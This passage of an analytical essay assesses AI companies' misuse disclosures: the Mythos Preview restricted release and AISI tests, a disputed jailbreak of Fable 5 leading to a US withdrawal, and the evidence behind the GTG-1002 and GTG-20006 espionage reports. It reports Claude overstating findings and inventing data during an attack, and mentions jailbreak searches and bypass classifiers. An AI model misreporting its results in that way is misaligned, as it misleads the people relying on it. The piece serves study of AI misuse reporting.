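Less informed guesses spread too. In the LessWrong post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, orthonormal (2026) took the notice as evidence that AI had found an efficient way, at least in theory, to solve one of the problems today's encryption relies on. A commenter replied that it could equally mean an intelligence agency was about to have a working quantum computer. Both explanations fitted what the public knew. Many people also confused the secret discoveries with Anthropic's lattice research, which had appeared two days before the government's notices.

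Operators need to know what to replace in order to protect themselves, but as Valsorda's inference shows, even a partial warning that tells them this gives a clue to what is weak. The companies gave more clues when they said that the flaw was mathematical, that it did not involve lattices, and that two laboratories had found weaknesses separately. A rival government with capable AI could use these clues to narrow its search, but a small business could do very little with them.

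### The companies' reply

Anthropic and OpenAI answered that defenders do not need the details, because everyone can respond by "taking the steps the NSA has laid out". The companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They also defended the research itself, arguing that cryptographers trust a system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

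Their reply is persuasive about the method of attack. Defenders can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, because a replacement already exists, so *D* is small. *A* is large because an adversary who learned the method could use it against anyone who had not yet switched to the replacement.

It is less persuasive about the names of the algorithms. A name would help defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also show adversaries where to direct their own models. That may have been a good reason to withhold the names at the start of the week. By the end of the week, secrecy offered less protection, because anyone planning an attack could have started with the candidates that Prince, Valsorda and Schneier had discussed, while a cautious administrator still had no reliable confirmation.

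The companies' point about adversaries also implies that secrecy can work only for a limited time. If five other laboratories each had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the weakness within a year, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 67 per cent. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, so rediscovery is realistic. Withholding the details can give defenders time to replace the old algorithms, but it doesn't remove the need to replace them.

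### Partial remedies

Private briefings let a company give details to the people best placed to use them. Cloudflare, for example, carries a large share of web traffic and can protect many customers at once. But a briefing helps only the organisations that receive one, and it can silence the experts others would normally ask. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. He proposes briefing independent cryptographers and allowing them to talk publicly. He also wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

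The government may soon have more say over who receives such briefings. Reuters reported in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering a requirement to see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Such a requirement would give the NSA early warning of threats to American systems, but because the agency also breaks codes, it would have more influence over when everyone else learns that a code is weak.

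**Delayed publication** lets outsiders check a claim eventually. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced within about a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the maker, the product and the date its deadline expires, but giving no technical details. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and set no date. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would be too short for a change that takes years, but the companies could promise to publish once a stated share of important systems had stopped using the algorithm. In the meantime, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings, a short code computed from the document that would reveal none of its contents but would later prove that they had not altered it.

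**Review of an unredacted version** can provide a check sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed an unredacted Anthropic risk report. For a complete attack on an encryption method, independent cryptographers could also generate a secret key and ask the company to recover it, which would confirm the result without showing them how the attack works. The test would have to be private, because the type of key would reveal which algorithm was weak. If the flaw only made an attack somewhat faster, the test would not work and the reviewers would need to see the mathematics. In either case, the public would benefit only if the reviewers were free to say that the company had overstated the danger or hidden something that defenders needed.

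## What companies and governments do after a warning

After a warning, a company can restrict its users and models, and a government can restrict the company. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking, and in June the US government made the company withdraw two of the model's successors.

### What companies change on their own services

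Companies usually respond first by banning the user, but people often get around bans, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the operator of the life scientists' platform did. A ban still delays users and sometimes makes them lose unfinished work, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports include no estimate of how much misuse bans prevent.

New classifiers are easier to test, because a company can try a known technique against them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one that the company trained in June to stop a technique for getting past the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure applies only to this technique, which Anthropic already knew about. According to Anthropic's summary, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation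 (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks, ways past a model's safeguards that work for many kinds of request. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the search took more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. This figure doesn't measure how many criminals the safeguards stop.

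Companies also check who their users are. OpenAI offers a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to security teams it has vetted, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. Claw Times reports that since 1 June OpenAI has required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to log in with a method that resists phishing. A criminal who steals a vetted user's account can bypass the vetting. In one of Anthropic's September cases, an attacker stole a Claude customer's access key.

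In Anthropic's September threat report, all but one of the cases involved only the company's weaker models, which is weak evidence that stronger restrictions work. But Fable 5 was released publicly only in June and the report's cases end in August, so criminals had little time to misuse it. Even if misuse of Fable did fall, criminals might just have moved to another company's model.

### What companies tell one another

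The best evidence that sharing intelligence works comes from individual cases. A lead from WhatsApp helped OpenAI find the Cambodian scam network, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to one of the nine influence operations it identified. In each case, the company that received the information banned accounts it might otherwise have missed. Nobody has shown that such exchanges reduce total misuse.

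The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Members share this information privately, so the public cannot tell how often they do so or whether a shared warning has stopped a crime.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

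Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its researchers had found that the model could discover complex flaws in software, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and combine them into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons the company avoided a general release.

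The model had also found many flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of them were still unfixed when it announced the model. A public release would have let attackers use the model to look for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them.

Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that could do the repairs, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software received the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

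#### What independent testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave the public a way to check Anthropic's warning by publishing *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test. On short, expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

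Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which imitated industrial control systems. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results may overstate the danger, because the simulations had no human defenders and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. They may also understate it, because the model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit.

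In May the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first network could easily be chance. The success on the second network is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

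These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but Anthropic's lead over other developers was short. According to The AI Track, the institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 2 of 10 attempts and did slightly better than Mythos on individual expert tasks. Withholding Mythos Preview could delay public access to this level of ability by a month or two at most.

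#### What defenders did with the time

By Anthropic's count, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by early June. The company separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The Decoder reported that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings the model had rated serious and judged 90.6 per cent of them genuine.

Fixes came much more slowly. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, or about 12 per cent, had been fixed. Maintainers may have fixed others without telling the company, and the total includes flaws that other Claude models found. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who cannot write fixes as fast as a model can find flaws. The head start from a restricted release is much less useful if most fixes come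 after the restriction ends.

The figures also measure defenders' work rather than prevented attacks. The closest thing to a prevented crime was at a partner bank, where Mythos Preview helped staff block a fraudulent transfer of more than $1.5 million. Anthropic is the only source for this account, and nobody has suggested that the fraudster used AI.

The official advice in Britain was more limited than the American response. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs, and referred them to a certification scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. Most of this would have been good advice without Mythos, but the test results gave security staff a reason to ask sooner for the money to follow it.

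### The US order and the June withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the NSA would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", partly from a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

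The order also directed the Treasury to lead the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

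#### A disputed jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

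Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker almost no extra help. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself after losing access to its market, so it had an interest in the result.

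The dispute's outcome fits both accounts. Anthropic fixed the problem, as officials say they had asked it to, with only one new classifier. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited the talks with "significant progress". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal.

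#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers found the letter surprising. The letter relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers' remote use of software was not an export.

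A company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. After it showed the government what the model could do, officials asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies received the model at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

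The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to compulsory approval. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank does not object to the power itself and accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

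### How far the companies' own warnings led to these actions

Fairly strong evidence suggests that the Mythos warning led to the June order, although the order's text names no company or model. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had spent the previous ten weeks working with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies as the government developed the approach in the order. That work began about two weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview. The order also resembles Project Glasswing, since both give early access to trusted partners who protect critical infrastructure. The Center for American Progress says that Mythos triggered the order.

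Anthropic's warnings played a less direct part in the withdrawal of 12 June. The immediate cause was another company's discovery, which senior officials learned of through that company rather than from Anthropic. But a way past a model's safeguards matters only if the model is dangerous, and Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning that its Mythos models were. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Officials would have had much less reason to fear this if they had thought the model was ordinary.

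Politics may also have contributed. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that other models with similar hacking ability faced only the voluntary system. Capability alone does not easily explain this different treatment, though the government could answer that only Anthropic had left a reported problem unfixed.

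OpenAI's own disclosure led more directly to the limits on GPT-5.6, because the government requested them after the company's private demonstration. The government restricted the release even though OpenAI had not issued an alarming public warning. The company had stated that the model did not reach its Critical threshold for cyber misuse and had failed to produce a complete working attack on the Chromium and Firefox browsers.

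### How consequences affect candour

Anthropic's April warning had benefits as well as drawbacks for the company. Some of the world's largest technology firms became its partners, and officials consulted it while writing national policy. Critics see such benefits as a self-interested motive for issuing warnings, but the benefits also give companies a reason to disclose dangers they might otherwise keep to themselves.

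The June withdrawal gives companies a reason to disclose less. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that people would probably find ways past the safeguards. Three days later the government shut the model down over one such discovery, and the earlier admission did not protect the company. A competitor might reasonably leave a similar warning out of its next launch announcement.

Whether a company loses less money by staying silent about a weakness depends largely on how likely someone else is to find it. Suppose reporting the weakness carries a 10 per cent chance that the company will be forced to withdraw its model, which would cost $300 million. Reporting then costs $30 million on average. Suppose also that the company would lose $400 million if it stayed silent and an outsider exposed the weakness, because officials would no longer trust it. Silence costs $20 million on average if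 the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, which is less than reporting costs, but $80 million if the chance is 20 per cent. These invented figures leave out the harm to other people, which is the main reason to report and the one a company is most likely to underestimate.

Outside testing helps keep developers candid because it makes hiding problems risky. But the consequences of a report also influence whether outsiders file one. A researcher who has seen one report lead to a worldwide shutdown may hesitate to file another, while a rival of the developer may be too eager to file one.

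The public record since June shows no obvious decline in companies' willingness to publish bad news about their own models. In September Anthropic admitted in a threat report that several safeguards had failed, and OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold. This is weak reassurance, because the public record would not include a warning that a company decided not to give.

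Companies are more likely to tell the government more and the public less, or to tell the public later. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them its threat reports before publication. Officials can act on an early copy while the case is still active. They could also ask the company to remove something embarrassing, and readers of the published version would not know. The December cryptography statement followed the same order, with the government informed before the public.

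Clearer rules would reduce the penalty for honesty, because companies could predict the consequences of a disclosure. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score low on at least the first two. But Anthropic proposed the scale just after losing a dispute over how to judge that technique, so officials and independent researchers should help set the scores.

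The US government has rules for releasing AI models but has not published them. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, and Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued for information about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the list of models the framework covers is unknown, as is whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's AI Security Institute could no longer check a warning about an American model before the model is released, as it did with Mythos Preview.

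## Checking a company's warning against outside evidence

Britain's AI Security Institute could check Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview by running the model. A threat report is harder to check because it describes past events, and the company holds most of the records. Outsiders can still test parts of the report if they separate its claims about whether a crime took place, who committed it, whether that person used the company's model, and how much the model helped.

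Victims can confirm that a crime took place, and their computer logs may show when and how. Security firms and governments may have tracked the same criminals by investigating their attacks. If they found the same web addresses or malicious files as the company did, both accounts very probably describe the same operation. But victims and security firms do not normally see a criminal's conversations with a model. The police sometimes do, after seizing a phone or obtaining records from the company, and some of that evidence ends up in court files. Tests of the model can show whether it was able to do what the company describes, but they can't show whether it did so in that case.

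### The GTG-1002 report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) has drawn more criticism than most threat reports. It concerns GTG-1002, a group that used Claude Code in September 2025 against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state.

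Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It named none of the targets, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened. If a handful means four, the attackers got into about 13 per cent of their targets. Even with an exact success rate, readers could not judge how much the model helped unless they also knew how often similar groups succeed without AI.

The best-known figure is that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic has not always described it as a share of the same thing. The full report gives it as a share of "tactical operations", and the shorter announcement as a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the model had automated this share of "the work that previously required humans" (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum,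 AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

These totals differ because the tactical work leaves out the framework, the software that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Anthropic has not published the hours involved, but suppose the operators spent 300 hours on the framework and the attacks would have taken people another 700 hours. If the model did 85 per cent of the attack work, it did about 60 per cent of the whole project.

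Anthropic gave times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the operator's share of the time was between about 1 and 14 per cent. Anthropic estimated people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20 per cent, so either it did not measure effort in minutes or these examples were more automated than most.

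The company based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. It first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can also send several requests per second. The speed is therefore better evidence that the attack was automated than that the model was making good decisions.

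Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic gave no error rate, so the 80 to 90 per cent of the work it attributed to Claude may include much that was useless. The company deserves credit for disclosing the errors, because they make its product look less capable and the attack less dramatic.

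### What security researchers objected to

Some critics called Anthropic's report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Most published objections were narrower. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), for example, focused on how much of the attack the model carried out.

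Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that existing tools could already detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with the company, but did not want to give them to the general public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other AI developers. This answers part of the complaint, since those organisations could search their own systems. But a hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement could not do the same, and an independent researcher could not use the indicators to check Anthropic's account. No recipient is known to have published its findings.

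Anthropic largely agreed with Beaumont about the techniques. Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The company claimed that AI let the group work much faster and attack more targets at once. Graham's preliminary estimate was that the model contributed the work of a ten-person team with one human manager.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated, which "could have been done with standard tooling", and how often people had to intervene. Anthropic had estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Klein said that Claude did not move from mapping a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the results, and that this was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic. But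 Anthropic had announced an attack "executed without substantial human intervention", and many readers would not have guessed from this that people approved every important step. Anthropic has not published the comparison with standard tools that Easterly asked for.

The attribution to China also rests mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Klein and Graham pointed to the network the group used to disguise its location, overlaps with known Chinese groups, and targets that would interest Chinese intelligence. The operators also kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because millions of people share them and a careful impostor could imitate them. The network evidence may be much stronger, but Klein said he could not reveal everything.

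Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could use their own. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice. A later case makes their choice look less strange. In September 2026 Anthropic described GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group probably based in Changsha, which used Claude against about 50 organisations. Two of its members were computing undergraduates, and one was applying for a job at a Chinese security company. They may simply have preferred Claude. This evidence helps explain the choice that puzzled Saade, but it also comes from Anthropic, so nobody can use it to check the original attribution.

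Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented the whole operation. Graham repeated the main claims in testimony to Congress, where knowingly making a false statement is a crime. Anthropic also said it had notified affected organisations, which could have contradicted its account. It is more plausible that the operation was real but Anthropic overstated how independent and effective the model was.

### How one account became many

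Several sources that seem to support Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 take their information from Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists more than 20 techniques, but the entry's data file cites Anthropic's report as the source for them. The entry calls the group a "likely" China-linked actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) also relied on the company's account of the attack when it wrote to ask Anthropic to testify.

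Some retellings introduced errors. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, refers to about 30 "US targets", although Graham's written testimony describes foreign governments and global companies. The article also repeats the rate of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected a month before the hearing Lee was writing about. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a reference database, lists the campaign as lasting 18 months. Nothing in Anthropic's report supports this, and Graham testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

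Suppose a reader thinks a threat report is as likely to be accurate as not. If a security firm working separately would find matching traces for 60 per cent of accurate reports but only 3 per cent of inaccurate ones, a match raises the odds that the report is accurate to 20 to 1. Repetition on other websites, however many, doesn't change the odds if those websites repeat accurate and inaccurate reports equally often.

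The same caution applies to Anthropic's statistics. Guru and colleagues arranged for some of their findings on banned accounts to appear in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which many security staff read, but the data still came from Anthropic.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Evidence from 2026 has made the kind of attack Anthropic described much more believable, but it doesn't confirm the details of this one. Some support already existed when the report appeared. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

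In February 2026 there was still good reason to doubt that a model could run a whole operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert assessment, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as TechInformed reported. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack. The test shows how quickly the ability arrived, but it is weak evidence of what Claude could do in September 2025, because Mythos Preview is newer and stronger than any model GTG-1002 could have used.

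Security companies have since seen similar behaviour in their own investigations. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), which covers state-aligned hackers, describes AI that explored networks and moved through them autonomously. In one case, Trend Micro found that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, had used generative AI to improve a publicly available attack on a WordPress plugin. That group used AI to prepare an attack, a smaller role than the one Anthropic described for Claude.

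Governments can also test open-weight models without asking the developer. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) refers to one such assessment of cyber ability, published jointly by the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, on 23 July 2026. Such tests would be especially useful if a criminal ran a model privately.

Most evidence that attackers use AI comes from incident and threat reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that these sources rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend, and more incidents will not solve this problem. For GTG-1002, the public still has no named victim, no published indicators and no independent measure of the model's share of the work.

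### How much Microsoft confirms about GTG-20006

Anthropic's 2026 account of the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 is easier to check because the company published indicators of compromise, said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, and pointed to a Microsoft report on how the group delivered its malware.

Microsoft (2026) published that report on 31 July, about six weeks before Anthropic's. It describes a campaign called CaptiveCrunch, in which attackers took control of Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues and sent guests to fake sign-in pages or fake software updates. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments have linked Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

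| Anthropic's claim about GTG-20006 | What Microsoft reported | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The group has links to Midnight Blizzard | Storm-2945 is part of Midnight Blizzard | Strong, if both companies mean the same group |
| It reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi | Attackers compromised many hospitality networks in several countries | Strong |
| It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi | Affected networks had similar equipment, which suggested a shared service, but Microsoft was still investigating | Partial |
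| It used AI at every stage | AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations | Partial |
| AI agents rebuilt malware when security products detected it | The group revised its malware rapidly | Weak |
| The model was Claude | Microsoft names no model | None |
| It copied drone makers' mailboxes and took 300,000 identity records | Microsoft does not cover these thefts | None |

Microsoft therefore confirms a good deal about the attacks and the attackers but very little about Claude, which is unsurprising because it was examining victims' networks and malicious files. Still, one program contained explanatory comments so detailed and consistent that Microsoft thought an AI model might have helped write it.

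The two companies' evidence also fits together in ways that are unlikely to be coincidental. Microsoft noticed similar equipment at the affected venues but did not know how the attackers had got in. Anthropic, which could see some of the attackers' work, reported stolen administrator passwords at the companies that ran the networks. Anthropic also lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes one that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service".

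A specific shared name like this is better evidence than a shared method. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who rely on AI agents may start using much the same techniques, which would make groups harder to tell apart by their methods. If so, investigators will need to match servers, files and accounts, and companies that publish no such indicators will be asking readers for more trust than before.

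Microsoft's account is not fully independent, because it thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. But there is other support for the hotel attacks, which the security firm ReliaQuest described on 23 July. Four days later, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) relayed researchers' findings from several American cities and from India and Saudi Arabia. Those findings dated the campaign to June, while Microsoft had seen it since early May. Such differences are normal when organisations have different customers, and this one is mildly reassuring because reports copied from one source usually give the same date.

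### Crimes that others revealed first

Checking published cases cannot show which cases a company left out. For that, outsiders need crimes that came to light in some other way.

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven other people. Six days later the Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning it. The sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that the model's responses had contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity, and that the company was helping the investigation. It did not say whether its systems had flagged the conversations before the explosion. OpenAI's next threat report, in February 2025, included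 case studies on surveillance, scams, propaganda and hacking, but none on this attack.

In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four people. The next month, federal investigators disclosed in a case against an alleged accomplice that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They did not name the program, so the public could not tell which company to ask about it.

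A chatbot's records can be evidence in a criminal case even if the chatbot didn't help anyone commit the crime. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They presented an image of a burning forest and fleeing crowds that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. Such an image can be evidence of what a suspect was thinking about, but it isn't needed to start a fire.

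In each of these cases, the company may have missed the conversations, seen them and judged them harmless, or kept quiet because of a police investigation. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account before the killings, but the public learned this only afterward.

In these cases, threat reports mostly describe groups such as scam centres, hacking teams and propaganda networks, which investigators can trace across many accounts. People who plan violence alone appear mainly in police statements and court files, so someone who read only threat reports would probably underestimate how often violent offenders consult a chatbot. Court files, in turn, underrepresent espionage because foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial. They also leave out criminals who were never identified, since police find chat records mostly when they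 have a suspect's devices.

### Transparency indices

The two best-known indices of AI developers cover transparency or safety in general, and misuse disclosure is a small part of each. Stanford University's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* checks whether a company discloses each of 100 items, including its training data, its computing resources and how people use its models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had also revised the items, so reduced disclosure does not explain the whole fall.

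The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade developers. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, eight experts considered 35 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. They used public documents and companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer | Stanford score, out of 100 | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
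| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

Neither index is a good guide to how a company reports misuse. IBM scored highest on the Stanford index, with 95, but does not regularly publish reports on criminal use of its own models. OpenAI has one of the longest series of such reports but scored below average. Microsoft, which also publishes them regularly, appears in neither index.

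An index of misuse disclosure would need to score whether a company publishes indicators, gives the date of the first misuse as well as the date of the ban, explains how it chose its cases, and corrects its mistakes. It should also adjust for what each company can see. Counting published cases would be a poor measure, because a company could raise its score by reporting one operation as five cases.

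### A checklist for readers

A report can have strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, so it is best to rate each claim separately. This list runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Articles and databases that only repeat the company's account do not move a claim up the list.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company states the claim without evidence that others can examine | The model did 80 to 90 per cent of GTG-1002's tactical work |
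| 2 | The company publishes details that readers can check themselves | OpenAI traced 34 of 36 articles on a false think tank's website to other sources |
| 3 | Independent testers show that the model could do what the company describes | The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks |
| 4 | An outside body supports the claim but relied partly on the company's information | Microsoft found that Storm-2945 used AI, after working with Anthropic and OpenAI |
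| 5 | An outside body finds the same crime from its own evidence | ReliaQuest described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks before Microsoft and Anthropic did |
| 6 | Victims' records, seized devices or court evidence show both the crime and the use of the model | Las Vegas police found that the bomber had consulted ChatGPT |

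## When a warning informs and when it alarms

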